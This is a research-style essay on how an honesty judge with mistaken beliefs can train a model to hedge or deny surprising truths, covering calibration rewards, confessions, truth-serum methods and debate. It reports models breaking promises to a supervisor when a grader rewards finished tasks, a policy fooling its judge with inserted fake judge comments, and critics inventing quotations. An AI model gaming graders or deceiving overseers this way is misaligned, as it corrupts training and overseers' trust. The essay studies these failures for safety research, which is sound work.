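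A simpler test would state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognize this as a test and choose whatever it thinks the evaluators want. The approach also failed when the documents described only the grader's preference, because models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

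They also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then giving it a task that required the tool. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

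This is the best available evidence that a model's honesty can come to depend on what it thinks a grader rewards. It comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and nobody has tried the method on factual questions. The method is also imperfect. When the researchers tested it on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

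To adapt the method to surprising truths, an auditor could teach one copy of the trained policy that the honesty judge rewards plain reports of recent discoveries while users prefer caution, and teach another copy that the judge rewards caution while users prefer plain reports. If only the first copy reported the Riemann proof plainly, the policy would be following the judge. If both copies stayed vague, the policy could still be evasive out of habit.

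### Hedging that comes from other training data

Developers already run some of these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one that compares what a model believes with what it states. Anthropic asked the model directly whether an invented theory or concept existed, then asked how people typically apply it. A model counts as dishonest if it rejects the invention when asked directly but answers the second question as if the invention were real. Mythos Preview was the most consistent of the Claude models tested. This test detects false claims that a model accepts to suit the user, so a version for surprising truths would need to detect true claims that the model leaves out.

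Anthropic scores models on difficult factual questions by subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of correct ones, and Mythos Preview had the highest net score. This score can't distinguish caution from evasion, because it stays the same when a model stops giving ten correct answers and ten wrong ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, this later model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more wrong answers, but its net score was almost the same.

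Anthropic also had a version of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, score how well Mythos Preview followed the company's constitution in about 1,000 conversations. The honesty score covered epistemic cowardice. Mythos Preview did at least as well as earlier models on all 15 scores, but Anthropic cautions that the judgments may inherit the grader's biases. A grader that wrongly treated a question as open could score an evasive answer as well calibrated.

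In the clearest case of excessive hedging in the Mythos Preview assessment, the model was asked about its own experiences and often replied that it didn't know what it was or couldn't tell whether its contentment was authentic. Anthropic traced examples of these replies with influence functions, which estimate which training texts most affected an output, and often found material about the model's character, specifically about uncertainty over whether AI models are conscious. The hedging had nothing to do with a misinformed judge. Anthropic considers some hedging appropriate, since the model probably can't observe its own workings reliably, but it found the amount excessive and sometimes "overly performative".

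Forcing an answer is much less useful when the question is whether the model is conscious. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that interviewed two earlier versions of the model, found that it usually gave a qualified "yes" when pressed. No answer key exists, so nobody can score that reply. Pressure may also create an opinion that wasn't there before. In some other conversations, Anthropic saw the model give in to persistent questioning about its values.

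*Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* contrasts two explanations for this hedging. Anthropic may have trained the model to express uncertainty, or it may have explained its reasons for being uncertain and the model may have come to share them. The post quotes Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, as saying the company wanted Claude to respond with uncertainty that reflects Anthropic's own. That supports the first explanation, although Fish added that the company would also want the replies to reflect any independent view the model had.

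Hedging can come from old literary conventions. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) studied a language model trained on classical Chinese, in which officials often say they are too foolish to know before giving a detailed answer. The model expressed uncertainty in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question and 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones, where it made things up. These figures come from successive stages of one training run, so they are only suggestive.

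An auditor who finds a lot of hedging should check whether it is more common on the kinds of answers the judge flags before changing the judge. Hedging from character training should appear mainly in answers to questions about the model itself, and hedging from a literary convention should appear wherever a question resembles the old texts. Neither kind should be more common on truths that the judge finds surprising.

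### Common wisdom and sincere mistakes

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a related fault, "parroting common wisdom". When answers are hard to check, models tend to apply familiar ideas at length, even ideas of limited relevance, because this impresses human and machine graders. The report distinguishes this from excessive concern for acceptability, in which a model avoids true statements that might offend someone. It presents both mainly as observations. A judge built to detect such faults had a correlation of 0.595 with human ratings, and the researchers don't know whether it would remain reliable if they trained a model against it.

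The report also imagines a clergyman asking a chatbot about Copernicus in 1543. One version of the chatbot thinks Copernicus is probably right but says he is wrong. Another has learned from church texts that the earth stands still, and sincerely says he is wrong. Both give the same answer, but the tests above would expose only the first.

Training might lead a policy that knowingly repeats a popular falsehood to believe it. *do polymath llms love big brother*, a post on Overcoming Bias, argues that people can most easily think one thing and say another if they are allowed to stay silent on most topics, while those who have to explain approved opinions in detail to listeners who value coherence need deeper self-deception. A policy that has to write long, consistent answers for an honesty judge is in a similar position. It would have to defend the falsehood, avoid contradicting it elsewhere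 and keep the truth separate, and it might be simpler for training to change the belief itself.

No study here shows that a judge's penalties change what a model believes, but other kinds of training can. Højmark and colleagues rely on this for their test. They cite research in which claims implanted through invented documents survived hostile questioning and affected related tasks. Rewards may work differently, since they act on what a model says and don't give it text that supports the falsehood.

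If training does change the policy's belief, forced answers, repeated samples and stated probabilities will all match the popular falsehood, and an auditor who tests only the trained policy will conclude that it is honest but mistaken. The auditor therefore also needs a copy from before training. If both copies are given the Riemann certificate, and the old one answers that the hypothesis has a proof while the new one answers that it doesn't, training has damaged the policy's belief as well as its wording.

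## Changing the reward to protect surprising truths

Reference answers or a search tool can make the judge better informed, but neither removes every misconception. A developer may therefore also want a reward under which the policy does not lose out by stating a truth the judge may wrongly flag. Judge A, for example, flags 40% of surprising truths. At a penalty of 2, a policy that is 95% sure of such a truth loses 0.28 points on average by stating it, but gains 0.3 by hedging and 0.7 by repeating the popular falsehood.

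### Setting the penalty by the judge's worst band

For a claim the policy is certain of, the earlier limit on the false positive rate f can be turned into a limit on the penalty:

$$\lambda < \frac{1-f}{f}$$

The penalty could be almost 25 at Judge A's overall false positive rate of 3.9%, but only 1.5 at its 40% rate on surprising truths. The 40% rate was measured on 50 claims, and at the upper end of its confidence interval, 53.8%, the limit drops to 0.86. If the policy is 95% sure of a claim and the false positive rate is 40%, the penalty has to be below 1.34, or below 0.64 if a hedge would earn 0.3.

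A low penalty also encourages guessing. The table shows the effect on 1,000 ordinary questions, assuming that the policy knows how likely its best answer is to be right, that these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and that it answers whenever answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

| Penalty | Confidence needed to answer | True statements | False statements | Stating the surprising truth earns more than |
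|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 91% | 82 | 4 | neither silence nor a hedge |
| 2 | 66% | 280 | 57 | neither silence nor a hedge |
| 1.3 | 55% | 347 | 99 | silence |
| 0.6 | 35% | 439 | 212 | silence and a hedge |

Cutting the penalty from 2 to 0.6 keeps the surprising truth from being withheld or hedged, but it also leads to almost four times as many false statements. The popular falsehood still receives a higher reward than the truth, as it does at every penalty.

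A developer could lower the penalty for particular topics, such as events after the judge's training data ends, where the judge's disbelief is weak evidence that a claim is false. This is safer than lowering it for every claim to which the judge gives a low prior, because most of those claims are false. In the earlier example with a 2% prior, 980 of the 1,160 claims the policy asserted were false, and the lower penalty would apply to all 980.

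The size of the new penalty also has to affect the policy update. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel that effect, and not only when answers are rare. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) shows that this happens in every group with exactly two different rewards, and most groups in the paper's training runs had only one or two. Subtracting the mean without dividing made the size of the penalty matter again. In a group with two flagged answers and six replies of "I don't know", the flagged answers would then get advantages of −1.5 at a penalty of 2 and −0.45 at a penalty of 0.6, instead of −1.73 at both.

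### A verdict of "cannot tell"

A judge that can only accept or flag a claim must choose one even when it can't determine whether the claim is true. A developer could add a third verdict, "cannot tell", with a reward of 0, the same as for abstaining.

Suppose that judge A, when allowed to return "cannot tell", does so on 30% of surprising truths, still accepts 60% and flags only 10%. On similar falsehoods it accepts 5%, flags 65% and returns "cannot tell" on 30%. At a penalty of 2, a policy that assigns 95% probability to a surprising answer now gains 0.32 points on average by stating it, slightly more than it gets by hedging.

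A judge that can return "cannot tell" may also spare falsehoods, and how many depends on the information it has. In the example with the 2% prior, the judge gave every asserted claim a 15.5% chance of being true. If it returned "cannot tell" for anything between 5% and 50%, it would spare all 180 truths and all 980 falsehoods, because it couldn't distinguish them.

The judge also has to detect when it can't tell whether an answer is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on the internal activity of 16 open models and found a third signal, distinct from the signals for true and false. A developer might therefore be able to read "cannot tell" from a judge's internal activity instead of relying on its stated verdict. This verdict helps when the judge lacks information, but does little when the judge is confidently wrong,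 because its internal activity would then presumably show the signal for "false".

A policy can exploit the "cannot tell" verdict by making claims that nobody can check. Suppose a user asks what first led Riemann to his hypothesis, and the policy doesn't know. A guess based on the published record, with a 20% chance of being right, would lose 1.29 points on average. The policy could instead invent a remark in a private letter. If the judge returns "cannot tell" on 90% of such inventions, accepts 8% and flags 2%, inventing a letter earns 0.04 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. The difference is small, but any separate reward for helpfulness would increase it, because an invented story looks more helpful than "I don't know".

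A small penalty for every "cannot tell" verdict would discourage inventions, but it would also penalize surprising truths. Random checks avoid this. Suppose people look up 5% of the undecided claims and replace the verdict with the correct one. The invented letter then loses 0.05 points on average, and the surprising truth rises slightly, from 0.32 to 0.33. But the checkers need a rule for claims they can't trace. Letting these claims pass would allow the policy to keep inventing letters, while counting them as false would require it to supply a source for anything unusual.

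### Rewarding candor instead of agreement

A developer could also try to measure the gap between what the policy says and what it believes, and penalize that gap directly. The developer would use an auditor's forced questions to find out what the policy believes. Readers, or a model trained to imitate them, would estimate how much confidence the answer conveys.

Suppose the policy is 95% sure that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Suppose also that its hedge leaves readers 40% sure, "I don't know" leaves them 50% sure, and a denial leaves them 0% sure. The developer takes judge A's usual reward, with a penalty of 2, and subtracts 1.1 times the gap between the policy's confidence and the readers' confidence. The reward for the hedge drops from 0.3 to about −0.31, for the denial from 0.7 to −0.35, and for "I don't know" from 0 to −0.50. The reward for the plain truth stays at about −0.28,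 which narrowly makes it the best reply.

Training can also distort the measurement. The policy can close the gap by stating the proof, or by learning to answer the forced questions as vaguely as it answers users. A frozen copy of the policy from before training is harder to corrupt, because training can't change how it answers the forced questions when given the same search results. The copy will gradually fall behind a policy that is learning new skills, but it should remain a good guide for questions that depend on one web page.

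The developer can't drop the judge's verdict and reward only candor, because a policy with a false belief would then get full reward for stating it.

Confessions are separate reports that OpenAI rewards only for honesty, and they don't change the main reward. Barak and colleagues compare them to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for its answer. Their example is a hard programming task on which an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, denying the trick might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can instead admit it and show how it worked. If the judge confirms this explanation more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than denying it.

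After training on confessions, the models were much more likely to admit misbehavior and connect it to an instruction they had failed to follow. Confessions failed more often when a model was confused than when it had broken a rule on purpose. Confessions may therefore miss learned hedging, since a model that has learned to be vague may not identify its vagueness as a fault.

A more general objection is that the policy can falsely report that nothing is wrong. To reject that report, the judge has to find the fault by itself, which is as hard as checking the original answer, and harder still if the judge is misinformed. Suppose the policy has read the certificate, has told the user about "recent claims", and now reports that its answer reflected everything it knew. A judge that treats the hypothesis as open would rate the hedge as fully accurate and might accept this report 95% of the time.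 An honest confession would then have to pass more than 95% of the time to earn more reward, even though it has to mention the proof that the judge rejects.

Narrowing the judge's task may solve part of this problem. The judge could check only whether the policy's answer leaves out the main finding of the search results in the transcript. It could detect that the answer omits the proof announced in the certificate without accepting the certificate as true. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it wouldn't work for facts the policy learned in training, since they don't appear in the transcript.

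Even an honest confession comes after the answer, so the user still gets a hedged response. But every confirmed report that the policy had information its answer left out helps the developer find a question on which the judge may be wrong.

### Stating a confidence with every answer

The policy can always answer and state its confidence as a probability, instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know". The developer then needs a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest score on average when the stated probability matches the policy's actual confidence.

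Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. Its reward is

$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the grader marks the answer correct and 0 if it doesn't. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule from weather forecasting. A correct answer earns 0.99 if the policy states 90% confidence. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% and only 0.01 at 10%. Damani and colleagues prove that the average reward is highest when the policy gives the answer most likely to be marked correct and states exactly that probability.

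Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. Two thirds of the questions had one or both of those paragraphs removed. The calibration error in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy. The last two columns are averages over six tests that the model was not trained on.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
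|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded only for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A related approach puts a confidence target in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the aim of having one model follow any target. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the target at random during training and set the penalty to match. The model's refusals hardly depended on the target, and it refused too often even when the target was zero. They then had the model state its confidence and averaged the reward over all possible targets. This average works out to the RLCR reward, and training with it taught a small model to recognize its likely errors.

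He and colleagues traced the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and to penalties that grow without limit as the target approaches 100%. After they corrected both, a single model learned to follow the target. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined went from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. Obscure facts remained a weakness. On one test of such facts, a larger model's accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points, and a model trained with RLCR did equally badly.

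Stated confidence also avoids a problem with penalties, which can teach a model to stop answering. Che and colleagues had the model answer every question in training and let the developer withhold low-confidence answers afterwards. On the mixture of questions where Qwen2.5-1.5B had stopped answering, the share of answers confident enough to show rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7B model ended with 98% of answers shown and 94% accuracy. In these runs a small add-on read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they don't show that a model would state its confidence accurately in words.

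Che and colleagues also found that the scoring rule needs a separate reward for correctness. Under the Brier score alone, a model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.21 points on average even if it states 30%. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0%, it loses nothing. They show that giving correctness more weight than the Brier score removes this incentive at every level of accuracy.

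### Why the best report is the pass rate

Damani and colleagues graded answers by matching text, and Che and colleagues limit their claims to grading by a program. If an honesty judge does the grading, y is its verdict, and the probability that y equals 1 is the pass rate P. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P - \big[(c-P)^2 + P(1-P)\big] = P^2 - (c-P)^2$$

The reward is highest at c = P, so the scoring rule still elicits an accurate probability, but of the judge's approval rather than of the answer being true. For the surprising truth in the running example, P is 57.25%, so the policy does best by stating about 57% confidence when its actual confidence is 95%. Even if it were certain, it would do best by stating 60%.

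| Answer to the Riemann question | Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| It has a proof | 95% | 0.19 |
| It has a proof | 57% | 0.33 |
| It is still open | 90% | 0.81 |

RLCR provably favors the answer most likely to be marked correct, which here is the popular falsehood, because the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Giving correctness twice the weight of the Brier score, as Che and colleagues did in their experiments, widens the falsehood's lead in expected reward from 0.48 to 0.81. If the developer shows only answers with at least 60% confidence, users will never see the true one.

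The 57% applies only if the policy can't predict which surprising truths the judge will flag. If the judge flags this claim every time, the best report is close to zero.

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can try to undo them. For claims with false positive rate f and miss rate m, the corrected verdict is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{v - m}{1 - f - m}$$

where v is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if it flags it. On average, this equals the policy's true chance of being right. The RLCR reward can also be written as 2cy − c², and putting the corrected verdict in place of y makes 95% the best report again. The surprising truth then earns 0.90 on average. The popular falsehood belongs among the claims the judge finds plausible, so the developer would correct it with the rates for ordinary claims, 2% for f and 5% for m, and it earns 0.84. Telling the truth finally pays best.

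This correction leaves little margin for error. If the judge actually flags 50% of surprising truths, which is within the audit's confidence interval, and the developer corrects for 40%, the truth earns only 0.60. Correcting for an average rate also can't protect a claim that the judge flags every time. The correction may still be worth using if the audit is large and the developer can divide claims into narrow groups, but that work also gives the developer a good list of the judge's misconceptions to fix.

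### Charging for needless hedges

Because the damage shows up as hedging, a developer may want to penalize hedges. Proper scoring rules already do this to some extent. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* explains that RLCR penalizes correct answers that are unnecessarily uncertain. A correct answer loses 0.18 points at 57% confidence and almost nothing at 95%. Wu and colleagues also describe a variant that penalizes low confidence in correct answers more heavily. Both methods depend on the grader marking correct answers as correct.

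With judge A and a penalty of 2, subtracting 0.4 points from the reward for each hedge lowers it from 0.3 to −0.1. The surprising truth still loses 0.28 points, so the change adds no incentive to state it. Silence now earns more than hedging, and the popular falsehood earns more than either.

Suppose a group of eight answers contains five hedges, two true statements that the judge flags, and one popular falsehood that it accepts. Without a penalty for hedging, GRPO gives each hedge an advantage of 0.46 and the falsehood 1.11. With the penalty, each hedge's advantage drops to 0.35 and the falsehood's rises to 1.48. The policy would learn to deny the proof, but a dashboard that counts hedges would show an improvement.

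If the judge flagged only 2% of surprising truths, the plain statement would receive a reward of 0.80 and the hedge 0.3, so the policy would have little reason to hedge. A penalty for hedging makes sense mainly when a well-informed judge gives vague answers nearly full marks. The penalty should then depend on the gap between the confidence an answer expresses and the policy's actual confidence, because a fixed penalty on words like "perhaps" also penalizes honest doubt.

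### Rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

All of these rewards depend on a judge's opinion or on a measurement of the judge's errors. A method from research on crowds is meant to find the truth even when most of the crowd is wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is the state's best-known city. The minority who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg.

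Each person also predicted how others would answer. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered, so more people said no than the group had predicted. The "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that gets more votes than predicted, which here was no. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, and on state capitals it made 48% fewer.

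An earlier method of Prelec's, the Bayesian truth serum, turns the idea into a payment. Each respondent earns more for an answer that is more common than predicted, and for predicting the others accurately. Suppose ten judges say whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Three have search and say yes, and each expects 20% of the panel to agree. The other seven say no and expect only 5% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is 9.5%, and the actual share is 30%. Using the plain average of the predictions, the two answers score

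$$\ln\frac{0.30}{0.095} \approx 1.15 \qquad \ln\frac{0.70}{0.905} \approx -0.26$$

A developer who rewarded the policy in this way would favor the truth, although seven of the ten judges disbelieve it.

The method works only if an informed minority also foresees the majority's mistake and the respondents' errors are largely independent. Suppose that in 2018 the three judges that answer yes are copies of one model that accepted Michael Atiyah's "simple proof" as valid. Their votes and predictions could be the same as before, and the rule would select the wrong answer.

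Language models rarely meet these conditions. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) collected 125 votes per question from five models and compared five ways of combining them, including the surprisingly popular rule. None consistently improved accuracy. On a small set of very hard expert questions, reversing the rule's choice gave the right answer 80% of the time. The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at finding the correct one. Some pairs agreed more often than chance even when asked to pick a letter after reading a random string of characters, which suggests that shared facts don't fully explain their similarity.

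In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu found that several variants of the truth serum were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote of four models on 871 code-review questions, but reduced calibration error by 21–32%. Older evidence supports the idea. In *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, Goel (2023) applied a similar principle to the probabilities inside GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 and improved their *TruthfulQA* results by up to 24 percentage points. But those models were far weaker than current ones, and the method compared one model's own probabilities instead of polling several models.

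Agreement between models identifies right answers better on some tasks than on others, and shared errors seem to explain much of the difference. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. By contrast, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement between different models to choose among 12 solutions to each problem from a mathematics competition, and did as well as a perfect selector. Wrong solutions to such problems vary widely, while models that share a popular misconception give the same wrong answer.

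Peer prediction, a related method, has worked as a training reward. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score an answer by how much it helps a small model predict what other models will say. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it again with this reward. The larger model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the small one had only 135 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter judge that graded the answers directly gave worse results.

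In that experiment, three of the four models supplying answers were not told to deceive, and the fourth was told to lie. When the truth is surprising, the informed model is instead outnumbered by sincere but mistaken ones. Suppose the expert gives a 90% chance that another model will say the hypothesis is open. Reading "it is still open" raises this to 95%, and reading "it has a proof" lowers it to 70%. If the other model does say the hypothesis is open, the false answer scores ln(0.95/0.90), or about +0.05, and the true answer scores ln(0.70/0.90), or about −0.25. An expert that knew how few models had heard of the proof would not make this mistake, and the basic guarantee of honesty assumes such an expert. The guarantee can also hold approximately with a large and varied pool of models, but neither version covers models that collude.

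A developer could create the informed minority by giving only some judges search, but a developer who knows which judges have read the certificate can simply ask them.

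## Letting the policy argue for a surprising answer

A policy that has read the Riemann certificate can try to persuade a skeptical judge by putting the evidence in its answer. The developer doesn't have to change the reward, but this works only if the evidence is strong enough to outweigh the judge's prior and the judge weighs it correctly.

### How strong the evidence must be

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in terms of odds. A prior of 2% means odds of 1 to 49 that the claim is true. The judge multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

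$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{evidence})} = \frac{1}{49}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{false})}$$

To reach even odds, the judge needs evidence with the likelihood ratio of 49 given earlier. A judge with a lower prior or a stricter threshold needs much stronger evidence.

| Judge's prior | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed to reach 90% |
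|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 81 |
| 2% | 49 | 441 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 8,991 |

In the earlier example, the policy's bare assertion had a ratio of 9 and raised the probability from 2% to 15.5%. Further evidence needs a ratio of about 5.4 to bring the judge to even odds. Suppose the policy adds a link that the judge can't open. If the policy gives links for 90% of the true claims it asserts and 30% of the false ones, the link has a ratio of 3. The probability rises to about 36%, and the judge still flags the claim. If links raise the reward, the policy will also learn to attach them to false claims. Once every claim has a link, the ratio is 1 and links no longer count as evidence.

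A link the judge can open is much harder to fake. Suppose the judge finds a genuine certificate behind 90% of the true claims and one in 1,000 of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 900, and together with the assertion it raises the probability that the claim is true from 2% to 99.4%. Even a judge with a prior of 0.1% would reach 89%.

The judge has to confirm that the page belongs to the Lean communities, that the theorem they certified is the Riemann hypothesis, and that the independent checkers accepted the proof. It can do this without reading 17 million lines of Lean. A link to a paper claiming a proof would be far weaker evidence, since the many earlier papers claiming one were wrong.

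A real judge may still give such evidence too little weight, as several models did in the fact-checking experiment on recent events.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems through debate. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so honest arguments would tend to win.

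*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and the judge could not, but a tool showed the judge which quotations matched the text. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

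| Help given to the judge | Language model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% correct | 60% correct |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

These judges lacked information, and the model was close to guessing without help. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether debate can correct a judge that is confidently wrong.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and general knowledge, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Debate also beat the judge's unaided answers when the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see, but it had little or no advantage when the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

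They also let a single consultant choose which answer to defend, as a policy does when it argues for its own answer. The judge was as likely to believe the consultant when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one, so convincing the judge was almost no evidence that the answer was right (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones, so a truthful policy could do slightly worse with an opponent.

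Later work helps to explain the mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic that was free to agree or disagree assessed the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Debate raised the judge's score by 7–16 points compared with consultancy for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

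Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which had tended to reject correct solutions, and its largest change after debate was that it accepted more of them. This is an encouraging sign that debate could help judges accept surprising truths, although there is no evidence that Opus had rejected those solutions because of a false belief.

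### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a topic on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Each person judged specific claims before and after three rounds of argument from GPT-4o. One was whether men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure. The models could cite web pages, including unreliable ones. There were 448 sessions of debate and 448 of consultancy.

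| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its final advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics, and the second difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the advantage may come from the choice of judges, because the researchers ran the consultancy sessions first and then invited 51 of the 68 judges to the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully.

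For surprising truths, the judge's initial confidence matters more than its general views. Debate corrected 61.5% of people who were wrong but had less than 40% confidence in their answer, and 33.3% of those who were wrong with at least 70% confidence. If an honesty judge resembled the second group, a policy that argued well for a surprising truth would still fail to persuade it two times out of three.

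Rahman and colleagues used only language models to judge claims about climate change. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer sharply reduced the judges' accuracy, while debate gave steadier results.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over each pair. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Debate raised the share of correct human answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after), though the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve.

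The researchers also gave language models false beliefs by describing those beliefs in the prompt. The table shows how often three of these models chose the true statement.

| Judge with a false belief | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

Debate made two of the three models even less accurate, and the third still chose the false statement about 80% of the time. A belief from a prompt is an imperfect substitute for one learned in training. The prompt told the model to answer from an assigned perspective and also to change its mind if the arguments were good enough, so some models may just have been role-playing. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information and less when it has to overturn an existing belief, and on the Riemann question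 it would have to do both.

### Training with an opponent

These studies used debate to improve verdicts but did not train the debaters on the results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Gemini model, the policy, solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the final answers were right. In one condition the judge saw only the solution, and in the other it also saw a critique from a second copy of the policy.

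Without the critic, the policy soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that looked as if the judge had written them. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such comments. The policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when a program graded the answers against a key.

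The critic's reward could work against surprising but true answers. When the solver's reward was r, the critic's was 1 − r, so the critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. The critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did and often objected to ambiguous wording instead. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations, and the judge often accepted them.

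A critic with this reward would benefit from a judge's misconception. If the policy reported the Riemann proof, the critic could quote the August 2026 article in *Scientific American* that called the problem no closer to a solution. The quotation would pass a verification tool, since the article contains those words. A careful judge would notice that the article came out three months before the proof. The same article would have appeared whether or not a proof was coming, so it has a ratio of about 1. A judge with outdated knowledge might take it as confirmation that the problem is still unsolved.

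The policy could point out the date if it were allowed to reply. A rebuttal from the solver kept the weakened judge reliable for longer and improved the policy's accuracy, but it made no difference with the standard judge. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals added almost nothing, but their critic could agree with a correct solution, so there may have been fewer bad objections to answer.

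Kenton and colleagues also used correct answers to train a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict on each solution. The critic improved slowly, and they suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. A second experiment showed that the same model could learn to classify the solutions accurately, so the difficulty was convincing the judge.

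### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Another approach is to train the policy to write solutions that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that fooled it.

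Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. Training against a checker can therefore make a model's explanations clearer or its errors more convincing, depending on what the developer rewards.

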